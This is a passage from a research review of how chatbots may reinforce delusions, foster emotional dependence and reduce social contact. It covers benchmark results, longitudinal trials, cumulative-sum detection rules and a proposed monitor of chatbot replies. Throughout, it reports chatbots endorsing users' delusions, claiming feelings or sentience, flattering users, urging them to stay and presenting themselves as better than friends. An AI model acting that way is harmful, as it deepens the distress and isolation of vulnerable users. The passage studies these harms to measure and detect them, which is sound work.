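Brooks's case dates from 2025, and most of the Stanford logs involve GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) turns the logs into a test of how later models behave. It uses 589 conversation excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 of the users. In each excerpt, the original chatbot had clearly shown at least one of 16 behaviours. The tested model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. GPT-5.1 scores the reply, which is then discarded, and the next trial continues from the original text.

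The test thus starts each model in the middle of a conversation that has already gone wrong, with another chatbot's delusional messages presented as the model's own. Mehta and colleagues recommend a similar approach, arguing that developers should test whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as well as whether it avoids one.

The table gives the share of replies with each behaviour for a selection of models. High figures are bad in the first three columns and good in the last.

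| Model | Endorses delusion | Claims sentience | Ascribes grand significance | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 81.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 45.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 6.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 33.3% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 49.1% | 37.4% |
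| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 10.5% | 5.7% |

The chatbots' original replies are a misleading baseline. The researchers chose these passages because the chatbot had behaved badly in them, so almost any second attempt would look better. GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, endorsed delusions less than half as often when tested again. Part of that drop may come from the test leaving out features of the live product, such as system prompts and memory of other conversations.

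Compared with the repeated GPT-4o instead, GPT-5.4 is a very large improvement. The judge comes from the same company, so some caution is warranted, but a modest bias could not explain a gap between 36.7% and 1.2%. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions considerably more often than GPT-4o. Developers have since replaced several of these models, so the table shows what was achievable by mid-2026 rather than how today's chatbots rank.

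A model that rarely behaves badly hasn't necessarily detected the danger. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, rarely endorsed delusions, but it also hardly ever discouraged self-harm. Larger models and those that reason at length before replying were not consistently safer. When the researchers read the reasoning of a larger Qwen model, they found that it often classed the conversation as creative writing or role-play and carried on. The human raters had faced the same ambiguity, which the model resolved in the more dangerous way.

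When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before the usual passage, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. They also estimated that, after accounting for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and expressions of attachment by about six.

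This experiment gives better causal evidence than the logs alone, because the researchers decided how much of the earlier conversation the model saw. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since only long conversations could supply the longest histories. Still, the result suggests that a safety test with short conversations will make a chatbot look safer than it is for the people who talk to it most. The user's messages were fixed in advance, so the experiment can't show whether a better reply would have changed anyone's mind.

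### Simulated users and a running score

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, simulated the user's side of the conversation so that it could change too. They collected posts by 1,166 people who wrote frequently in Reddit forums about paranoia, hallucinations, feelings of unreality and similar experiences. The comparison group posted in forums on subjects such as cooking, engineering and physics, and was matched to the first group on writing style and activity. A small language model then imitated each person, using five of their old posts, and chatted for 34 turns with GPT-5 or a smaller model from the LLaMA or Qwen family.

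After every turn, the researchers calculated a "DelusionScore" from 0 to 1 using a classifier trained to distinguish posts in the first set of forums from posts in the second. The classifier had 93% balanced accuracy on posts it hadn't seen, and it was right on 76% of the conversational turns that two of the researchers had rated by hand.

With GPT-5, the scores of simulated users from the first group rose by an average of 0.021 per turn, while those of the comparison group fell by 0.013. The two smaller models produced almost the same pattern. Scores rose most steeply in conversations that questioned whether reality was real, where the chatbot might reply that some philosophers have proposed simulation theories. Such a reply contains nothing false, but it resembles the truthful sycophant in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, which misleads by choosing what to mention.

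Then the researchers gave the chatbot the current score before each reply. With GPT-5, the score fell by 0.019 per turn instead of rising by 0.021, and the other models again behaved similarly. The chatbots became more cautious and stopped elaborating on the users' ideas. Two people read 100 of the conversations and judged whether delusional language had decreased. Their judgments matched the experimental condition in 88% of cases.

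The reversal is encouraging because a single number in the prompt changed how the chatbots replied. Its effect on a real person is less certain. Language models played both sides of each conversation, and the simulated user may simply have followed the chatbot's lead more readily than a frightened person would. The score may also partly measure the topic. The classifier learned to treat posts from forums where people describe feeling unreal as delusional, though these people do not necessarily hold a false belief. A chatbot that changed the subject would lower the score whether or not the belief had weakened.

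### Would harmless conversations contain the same signs?

Nobody can yet calculate how many false alarms a delusion detector based on this research would raise. The Stanford logs come only from people who had been harmed, so they can't be used to estimate how often the same signs appear in other people's chats. Moore and colleagues therefore recommend their labels only for broad statistics or for choosing messages that a person will then check. Mehta and colleagues rule out using theirs for diagnosis, screening or automatic enforcement.

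Shimgekar and colleagues have a comparison group, but it is an easy one because people who post about cooking and home repairs are unlikely to sound delusional. The difficult cases are novelists, religious believers, amateur physicists and people who enjoy arguing about whether AI is conscious. They may use many of the same words as the 19 users, for just as many hours, and still be well. Mehta and colleagues warn that labels of this kind may be especially likely to be wrong for religious, figurative and fictional statements.

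For early detection, the most useful comparison would be between people like Torres and Brooks and users who began with similar questions and received similar flattery, but lost interest after a week or showed the chat to a sceptical friend. Researchers could use the logs to distinguish early signs that precede a delusional spiral from those that are merely common among curious people. Such users must exist, but they have no reason to contact a support group or a journalist, so researchers would have to recruit them before anyone knew how their conversations would turn out.

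## What do studies that follow people over time show?

In a longitudinal study, researchers ask the same people the same questions again weeks or months later. If Martin had joined one at the start of his four months, his first questionnaire would have recorded that he saw friends three times a week. Later ones would have recorded that he saw them less often, whether or not he mentioned it to the chatbot. The researchers could also have asked about things that don't come up in chats about football, such as how lonely he felt and whether he had tried to cut down.

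Questionnaires alone wouldn't show that the chatbot caused the drop, since Martin's friends might have moved away. To test the cause, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns people to different kinds of chatbot, or to using one or not. Most experiments so far have varied the kind of chatbot or added a little extra use, and they found little effect on people's social lives, but an experiment that took AI away from regular users did find an effect.

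### The MIT and OpenAI trial

In the four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, the 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues count 31,857 conversations, a little over one per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The questionnaires covered loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use.

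None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these four outcomes. But whatever condition they were in, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less and reported more dependence and problematic use. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or felt more drawn to it, also tended to report more dependence and problematic use.

The link with heavier use doesn't show that use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to talk. Suppose a participant's closest friend moves abroad in the second week. By the fourth week, the participant may be lonelier and talking to ChatGPT more, both because of the move. Adjusting for how lonely the participant was at the start wouldn't account for this, because the move came later. The extra hours with ChatGPT may still have made people lonelier. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign how much each person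 used it.

The absence of an effect from the assigned conditions is also limited evidence. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial compared ways of using it and can't show how any of them compares with not using it.

Phang and colleagues also report that voice use was associated with better well-being after they adjusted for time spent with the chatbot. This adjustment loses some of the advantage of random assignment, because voice may have affected how long people talked.

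### OpenAI's study of its own users

In a companion study, OpenAI followed real users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature, for three months. The company counted anyone who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users by voice messages on any day as a "power user" from then on, and compared this group with a random sample of people who used the feature. To protect privacy, only software read the more than three million conversations.

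OpenAI also showed both groups a short survey and received 4,076 responses. Power users were slightly more likely to regard ChatGPT as a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority in either group thought of it as a friend or preferred it to talking face to face.

Phang and colleagues report that their conversation classifiers correlated with the survey answers. The classifiers can therefore help describe groups. The researchers recommend this use but warn against treating the labels as precise descriptions of single interactions. In the trial, participants' dependence scores at the start did not show up clearly in what they wrote. The correlation may also not hold for all users, because OpenAI offered the survey only on its website, while the voice feature was at first available only on phones.

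The two studies together show how usage data can mislead. When people were randomly assigned to use voice, it made no significant difference to their loneliness or dependence. But in a separate set of nearly 400,000 conversations, voice conversations triggered most of the classifiers for emotional content three to ten times as often as text conversations did. Someone with only those logs might conclude that voice was the risk, when the difference may arise because people with something emotional to say prefer to say it aloud.

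### Wanting an AI more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave a cigarette without much enjoying it, and in severe cases people keep pursuing something that harms them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether liking and wanting diverge when an AI behaves as though it wants a relationship with the user.

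The researchers controlled this behaviour by altering the internal numbers of the model, Llama-3.1-70B. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and they trained a "steering vector", a direction in those numbers that corresponds to humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and personal interest in the user. They added a multiple of this vector to the model's numbers as it wrote. The multiplier, λ, ran from −1 for the coldest version, through 0 for the unaltered model, to +1 for the warmest. This let them vary one trait in small steps, and participants could not easily persuade the model to behave differently.

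Kirk and colleagues ran two trials with 3,534 British adults in total. In the main one, 2,028 people talked to one of five versions of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics, and to use a model with or without access to their earlier chats.

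The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) in the main trial. All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
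| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Liking and wanting moved in different directions over the month. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points as people tired of those versions and grew fonder of the others. The feeling of being understood also declined. Yet sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and rose faster with the relationship-seeking ones.

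Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so it may reflect the approaching farewell more than a steadily deepening bond. Participants could also choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of doing so were twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation, though people were not randomly assigned to the trials.

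None of this discernibly improved people's health. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general well-being into scores for emotional and social health. The relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects of the AI's warmth. People who had discussed their feelings for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

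Kirk and colleagues found that wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, a pattern they call a signal of dependency formation. That share is not alarming in itself, because wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would show the pattern by chance if the two were unrelated. The difference between randomised groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version of the chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one more for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional.

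Satisfaction ratings would miss most of this. A company that asked users to rate their first conversation would see the 11-point advantage and conclude that the warmer model was better. If it kept asking for a month, it would see the advantage shrink and might conclude that users were losing interest. Neither result would show that users were sadder to leave, wanted more AI companionship and were no healthier. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on ratings of single interactions, when relationship-seeking behaviour is most appealing.

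People in the trial became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot (λ = 0.5) and found the warmest version off-putting. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on the same scale. A company wouldn't need to build an extremely affectionate chatbot to produce these effects.

### Five weeks of emotional use, and a year later

People can also become more attached to an AI without any measurable rise in dependence. Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day. Another 60 people carried on as usual. (The lead author, Mohit Chandra, is not the Chandra who simulated delusional spirals.)

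Over five weeks, attachment ratings rose by 61% in the first group and 28% in the second. Dependence scores rose by 9.0% and 9.7%, a difference of −0.7 percentage points (p = 0.897). At the end, 13 of the 89 people in the first group and 9 of the 60 in the second had at least one of five signs of dependence, about 15% of each group.

Among people assigned to emotional use, discomfort when the AI was unavailable rose significantly, by 18%. It also rose by 16% in the comparison group, who had carried on as usual. Without that group, the whole 18% rise could easily have been attributed to emotional use.

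The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Its confidence interval for dependence runs from about −12 to +10 percentage points, and five weeks may be too short for anyone to lose control of a habit. Still, its results give a reason not to use attachment as a substitute measure of dependence. Attachment increased for 45 of the 89 people. Even if all 13 people with a sign of dependence were among those 45, a detector that flagged growing attachment would be right about only 29% of the people it flagged.

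Suh and colleagues surveyed the same people a year later, and 114 of the 149 replied. The five weeks of assigned emotional use had left no detectable effect on dependence, problematic use or loneliness. But people with stronger motives for using the chatbot at the end of the original experiment scored higher on problematic use a year later, whether they were looking for escape, company, entertainment or practical help.

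The researchers then estimated how much of each link was explained by using AI to manage feelings and difficulties, and how much by frequency of use. For people seeking company, emotional purposes accounted for 77% of the link and frequency for 22%. For those seeking escape, the figures were 52% and 17%. These percentages come from separate calculations, so they need not total 100%. Emotional purposes also accounted for the largest share among people who had wanted practical help, which suggests that starting for a practical reason doesn't protect someone from trouble later.

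Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so they can't show that it developed during the year. Some people may already have had trouble controlling their use in 2024 and reported strong motives for that reason. The questions about emotional purposes were also new at the follow-up, so the study can't show that anyone drifted towards emotional use. The measures of emotional and problematic use also overlap. The scale the researchers adapted counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of problematic use, which is close to asking whether someone uses AI to manage their feelings.

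Serious problems were rare in this group. Only seven people scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale. Those who didn't reply had been younger, more impulsive and more likely to report a mental health condition, so the study may have lost track of some of the people at greatest risk.

### Do people see less of one another?

The evidence on social withdrawal is mixed, partly because few studies measure changes in how much people see others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy users tended to stay heavy users. Those who used the chatbots most intensively at the first survey also used them more for company at the second, and shared more about themselves with the chatbots.

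At the follow-up, people who were more engaged with the chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links are weak: an extra standard deviation of chatbot use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplied together, they link an extra standard deviation of chatbot use to well-being only about 0.02 standard deviations lower.

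The analysis also used only the follow-up measure of in-person contact. It shows that heavier users saw other people less than lighter users did, but not that their contact had declined. Someone who had always kept to themselves would fit the result as well as Martin does. Loneliness or a move to a new city could also have led people to the chatbot.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence of cause in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, because they had people stop using AI. They randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 services and checked whether people were still sending messages to ChatGPT.

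People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations. This is a small effect, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. They also interacted with people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the gap in daily time spent socialising widened over the two weeks. They were still less lonely than the other group two weeks after the ban ended.

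Most people in the study had not been using AI for company. For 84% of participants, the most common use was productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in the collected conversations were relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas with colleagues. If these small exchanges explain the result, a chatbot can reduce someone's contact with other people even when they use it only for recipes and work. Daily time spent on AI made no difference to how much people benefited from the break, but those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more.

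Uneven dropout could have exaggerated the ban's effect. The two-week group had a completion rate of 86%, compared with 74% for the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI and the one-day group less than $6. This would exaggerate the effect if the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the uneven losses, but they could adjust only for characteristics they had measured. Participants also knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their answers. But they didn't report better moods, as they probably would have if they had merely been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

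Other experiments found no change. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard, summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming. In the five-week experiment, both groups firmly disagreed that AI had reduced their time with friends and family, averaging 1.34 and 1.25 on a scale from 1 to 5.

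These results don't necessarily conflict with the ban's effect. A trial of 183 people can reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it would probably miss one of 0.1. Adding a few minutes of chat each day is also a much smaller change than giving up AI after months of regular use. Ordinary AI use probably displaces some contact with other people, but the average effect seems small. None of these experiments tracked anyone through a withdrawal as deep as Martin's.

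Some people may benefit from using AI for company. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for company scored 1.2 points lower on a short loneliness scale than those who didn't, after adjusting for health, household and other circumstances. The difference was larger for people with few human contacts (1.6 points) than for people with many (0.7). But among users, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier.

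Chen and colleagues asked their questions only once, so they can't tell whether using AI made people less lonely or less lonely people were more likely to use it. Chatbots could also relieve loneliness in the short term and increase isolation in the long term, because someone who feels better after each conversation might have less reason to phone a friend. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found a two-way link between loneliness and greater chatbot use.

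### The dispute over "addiction"

Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to addiction. In *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025), Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux question the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" and ask for the kind of evidence that clinicians require to diagnose gaming disorder, such as loss of control and impairment.

Yan's 2026 review, *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, covered 51 peer-reviewed publications, 22 of which reported original findings about users' experiences or well-being. Yan rated 16 of the 22 as weak evidence about cause and effect and six as moderate, and found none that supported a firm causal conclusion. Most of the 22 were one-off surveys. Yan would reserve the word "dependence" for impaired control or real harm to someone's life, and would treat attachment as separate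 and possibly supportive.

Yan worked alone and didn't keep complete records of the searches, so other researchers can't fully check the selection. The review also excluded preprints, including the trials by Kirk and colleagues and the work by MIT and OpenAI. Adding these studies would strengthen the causal evidence, but it wouldn't settle the dispute in favour of addiction. Kirk and colleagues suggest that their results may fit displacement better, where AI use crowds out healthier activities, because they found no benefit to psychosocial health but little direct harm.

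Part of the trouble is that many measures of AI dependence borrow their questions from scales for social media, smartphone or internet addiction, and can fail to distinguish emotional from functional dependence. A programmer who can't finish her work during an outage might score much like someone who misses a companion chatbot. Dagnino and colleagues describe one study that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping, so evidence of attachment already counts towards a finding of addiction.

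Researchers who defend the addiction label think its critics are overlooking people who are already in trouble. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* presents users' own posts as evidence that chatbot addiction exists and takes three forms: escapist role-play, attachment to artificial companions and "epistemic rabbit holes". Such posts can show that some people struggle, but not how many. Treuer and Incze also favour an addiction framework for vulnerable users. They argue that because a chatbot is easy to talk to and always seems to understand, it may become unusually important to someone and change what that person expects from other people.

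Researchers dispute even the term "attachment". *Human-AI attachment* describes the classic psychological definition, in which an attachment figure offers comfort in distress and a secure base from which to explore the world, and separation from it is upsetting. De Freitas argues, in work that Harvard's HBS AI Institute summarises, that attachment theory is the right way to understand bonds with AI companions. The experiments tested only part of the classic definition. Kirk and colleagues asked about sadness when conversations ended, and Chandra and colleagues asked people whether they felt attached, but neither question tested whether an AI gives people the confidence to explore.

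An October 2026 editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, distinguishes a strong bond with an AI, which can support someone's life, from an inability to adapt when that particular AI changes or disappears. The author predicts that people who can't adapt will have lasting distress or disruption beyond what general dependence on AI would explain, but calls the idea a proposal, "not an established syndrome".

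Researchers could test that prediction by following users before and after a product changes. One study suggests that people's feelings about a companion may transfer to another chatbot more easily than the word "irreplaceable" implies. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), Hwang, Li and colleagues had 110 companion users talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week. By the third week, participants had begun to see it much as they saw their own companions. They still had those companions, though, so the study can't show how they would have coped with losing them.

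## How could weak signals be combined over time?

Martin's company can learn almost nothing about him from one login after midnight. If he logged in after midnight twice a week in spring and six times a week by summer, something has changed, though the company can't tell what from the records. To notice such changes, a company has to decide what to count and how to add up the counts from week to week.

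### What could a company count?

The table lists seven candidate signals. Each has innocent explanations that apply to a great many people.

| Signal | Harm it bears on | Where it is visible | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent use | Emotional dependence | Usage records | A new job that involves the chatbot |
| More late-night use | Emotional dependence, social withdrawal | Usage records and time zone | Night shifts or a new baby |
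| Drift from tasks to emotional purposes | Emotional dependence | Topics across the user's history | A recent bereavement |
| Repeated reassurance seeking | Emotional dependence | Wording and timing of messages | Waiting for medical results |
| Fewer mentions of other people | Social withdrawal | User's messages across their history | The user now chats mostly about work |
| Rising certainty in a belief | Delusion reinforcement | Conversations on the same subject | The user has found good evidence |
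| Distress at interruptions | Emotional dependence | Messages and login attempts around an outage | A deadline that day |

Frequency of use is the easiest signal to count but one of the least specific. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that signs of emotional dependence occur alongside high usage. But many heavy users are well, and in their rating instructions Sharma and colleagues count narrower behaviours as evidence, such as returning to the AI within a short time. They also grade how users treat other sources of help. Someone who keeps several is at most a mild case, someone who puts human support second is moderate, and someone who refuses all alternatives is severe. A system that followed the same person for months could detect movement along that scale.

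A shift towards emotional use may deserve more weight than hours of use, because it explained more of the link with later problematic use in the one-year follow-up by Suh and colleagues. It is also common. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of 18 Americans who used language models for emotional support, cites earlier research in which people started with practical tasks and gradually began to discuss personal concerns.

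Interruptions show how users react when the AI is unavailable. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Laestadius and colleagues in which Replika users reported intense feelings of loss after company policies or technical changes abruptly altered or ended the relationship. An outage affects everyone at once, so a company could compare one user's reaction with other people's, though outages are rare.

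A user's mentions of other people can become less frequent only if the user made some to begin with. Martin never wrote about his friends, so his count would stay at zero.

### Adding up small excesses

The simplest rule is a fixed limit, such as an alarm if someone has more than eight late-night conversations in a week. A cumulative sum rule, which engineers use to notice when a factory process is drifting, can detect smaller changes that last:

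S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is this week's count and m is the user's personal baseline. The allowance k is the excess over the baseline that counts as normal variation. Each week, the running sum S rises by any excess beyond the allowance and falls by any shortfall, but never below zero. The system raises an alarm when S passes a chosen threshold.

Suppose a user normally has two late-night conversations a week, the allowance is one and the alarm threshold is six. The third column below shows how the sum grows as the habit does. (The last two columns show a variation in which the system recalculates the baseline every week.)

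| Week | Count | Sum with baseline fixed at 2 | Average of previous three weeks | Sum with that average as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 6 | 9 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

With the fixed baseline, the sum passes six in week seven and triggers the alarm. The fixed limit of eight is never reached, because no single week comes near it. But a user who jumps from two conversations to nine for one week, then returns to two, exceeds the fixed limit without triggering the sum's alarm. That week adds only six to the sum, which then shrinks by one a week.

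The allowance keeps random variation from building up into an alarm. If a healthy user's weekly count varies randomly around an average of two, with each event independent of the others, these settings produce a false alarm about once in 900 weeks. Without the allowance, the average time to a false alarm would be less than a year. Even at one in 900 weeks, a million users would produce about 1,100 false alarms a week. Real habits also vary more than this calculation assumes, because of holidays, exams and illness.

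The same rule can combine several signals if the system first converts each one into the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In the earlier example, a remark appears in 15% of dependent users' conversations and 10% of other people's, so a conversation with the remark adds 0.41 to the sum and one without it subtracts 0.06. The rule then needs no separate baseline or allowance, because uneventful conversations lower the sum.

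Adding up the scores for different signals works only if the signals are independent. A new night-shift job could increase both late-night use and total use and leave less time for friends, so adding the three scores would count one innocent cause three times.

### Whose normal, and from when?

The last two columns of the table use the average of the previous three weeks as the baseline, assuming two conversations in each week before the table starts. The counts are the same, but the sum never rises above one because each week's higher count soon raises the baseline. With this rule, a user whose count rose by half a conversation a week could go from two late-night conversations a week to 28 in a year without triggering an alarm.

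A baseline that never changes causes a different problem, because someone who moves permanently to night shifts would keep setting off the alarm for years. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the old baseline until there is a good reason to replace it, such as the user explaining the new job. The company would then have to store that baseline between conversations.

A new user has no baseline, and a short trial period gives a poor one. If the system spends four weeks watching someone whose true average is two, there is about a 10% chance that it will set the baseline at one or lower. That mistake cancels out the whole allowance and makes false alarms common. Early measurements can also mislead because the instrument is still adjusting. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot linked to a wearable ring, found that recorded high-stress minutes rose after the first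 sessions. It suggests that this may partly be because the ring calibrates itself to each wearer over the first weeks.

Many users don't stay long enough to have a baseline. Others are already lonely or unwell when they start using a chatbot, so a system that compares them with their first month would treat that state as healthy.

### Tests on simulated people

Lai and Mihailidis (2025) tested the cumulative sum rule on text in *PersonaDrift*. They simulated eight people with dementia replying to a reminder system over 60 days, then made some replies gradually flatter in tone or less relevant to the question. Each person's baseline for tone was the average of their first ten replies.

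The rule detected flattening tone very well, with an F1 between .87 and 1.00, but its F1 for replies that wandered off topic ranged from about .05 to .51. Flattening tone moves a simple measure in one direction, whereas replies can go off topic in many ways. Martin's late-night logins are more like flattening tone, and a growing delusion is probably more like wandering off topic.

The researchers also compared classifiers trained on one person's replies with classifiers trained on everyone else's. For one lively, expressive persona, the general classifier's F1 for off-topic replies was about .4 with both fast and slow changes, while the personal classifier's was 1.00. But the personal classifier was trained on labelled examples of that person's decline, which a company could not have until the harm had happened.

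A real slow harm would be harder to detect than these simulated changes, which took only 6 to 20 days. The rule usually flagged flattened tone on the day it began, which suggests that even the mildest changes were obvious.

An alternative is to have a language model estimate the user's condition in each conversation and then compare the estimates. In *LongCounsel-8*, Li, He and Wu (2026) found that this works badly even when the individual estimates are fairly good. They generated 7,749 sequences of five counselling sessions, in which simulated clients expressed a preset level of depression on a scale from 0 to 24. All five existing methods they tested estimated the level in a session better than guesses that ignored the dialogue, but none estimated the change between sessions better than a baseline that always predicted no change. The methods detected at most 40% of the occasions when a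 client crossed the usual cut-off for depression.

This can happen because an estimate of change contains the errors of two estimates. The best method was off by about 2.6 points per session on average. A client who worsened from 8 to 12 could appear to stay at 10 if each estimate was two points off. Giving the methods earlier sessions reduced their errors, mainly because they then predicted smaller changes, which also made them miss more real improvements. Predicting no change was a hard baseline to beat because about half of the simulated clients were stable.

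Adding up evidence over many weeks should help with this problem, because random errors partly cancel out. A personal baseline also helps if the errors are consistent. If a classifier always rates Martin two points too high, his baseline is also two points too high, so comparing his later scores with it is still fair.

### Microsoft's proposal to monitor the chatbot instead

All seven signals require a company to study its users. In November 2026, researchers at Microsoft proposed watching the chatbot's behaviour instead. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, argue that a company can't measure psychological harm directly but can check every reply for behaviour that plausibly leads to it. They chose eight such behaviours:

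| Behaviour | What counts | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming consciousness | Saying it has inner experience or wants to go on existing | Discussing whether AI is conscious |
| Claiming human experience | Recalling a childhood, family or career | A story clearly told as an illustration |
| Claiming a body | Describing its own sensations or physical actions | Saying it searched the web |
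| Claiming emotions | Saying it misses the user | "I'm happy to help" |
| Reinforcing attachment | Asking the user to stay for the chatbot's sake | Offering to continue later |
| Encouraging the replacement of people | Presenting itself as better than friends or therapists | Saying it can complement other support |
| Promising unconditional agreement | Promising to back the user whatever the evidence | Supporting one particular decision |
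| Encouraging privacy violations | Helping the user track someone secretly | Explaining privacy risks in general |

Real labelled examples are scarce, so the researchers generated their own. For each behaviour, software wrote 700 single prompts and 300 longer scenarios meant to provoke it, and three chatbots replied to the ones that passed a filter. A language model then judged each reply three times for each of the eight behaviours, and the majority verdict became the label. This produced 47,062 replies with 373,873 labels, of which 2.7% were positive. A human annotator checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

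The best detector was a two-stage cascade. A small classifier that needs little computing power first picks out replies that might contain a behaviour, with a cut-off low enough to catch at least 90% of real cases in the development data. A language model then judges only those replies, and the system flags a behaviour only if both stages detect it. On human-labelled replies, the cascade had an average precision of .86 and a recall of .76. The language model alone had a precision of .80 and a recall of .78, but needed almost four times as many judgements. In WildChat, a large collection of ordinary conversations, the cascade cut the number of judgements by 97.1%, which matters to a company that handles billions of messages.

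All the detectors did worst on claims of emotion, with F1 below .6. They also had trouble with fiction. On real Replika conversations, the language model alone flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a body, and about three-quarters of those contained stage directions like those used in role-play. The cascade's precision there was roughly 76%, based on a small sample.

The cascade should flag a reply only if the language model also flags it, yet on WildChat the cascade flagged 1.5% of replies and the language model alone flagged 0.4%. The rates for ordinary traffic are therefore uncertain.

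### Do the warning signs cluster?

Akpinar and colleagues also ran the cascade on 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations in the DelusionEval collection, which comes from users who had been harmed. When a reply showed one of the behaviours, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as the average reply to show it too. Attachment reinforcement persisted most. Different behaviours also tended to appear in the same reply.

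This is good evidence that the behaviours are concentrated in some stretches of conversation, but weaker evidence that one instance leads to another. Suppose a tenth of conversations are role-plays in which each reply has a 50% chance of claiming emotions, and replies in other conversations never do. The overall rate would be 5%, but the rate after a flagged reply would be 50%, ten times as high, even though nothing builds up within a conversation. Comparing the rate after a flagged reply with the average for the same conversation would help to distinguish the two explanations.

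Either way, a company could count these flags each week and feed the counts into a cumulative sum. A chatbot that claimed once to feel an emotion would barely raise the sum, while one that begged a user every night to stay would soon set off an alarm. Akpinar and colleagues propose combining flags over time but don't test a specific rule for doing it.

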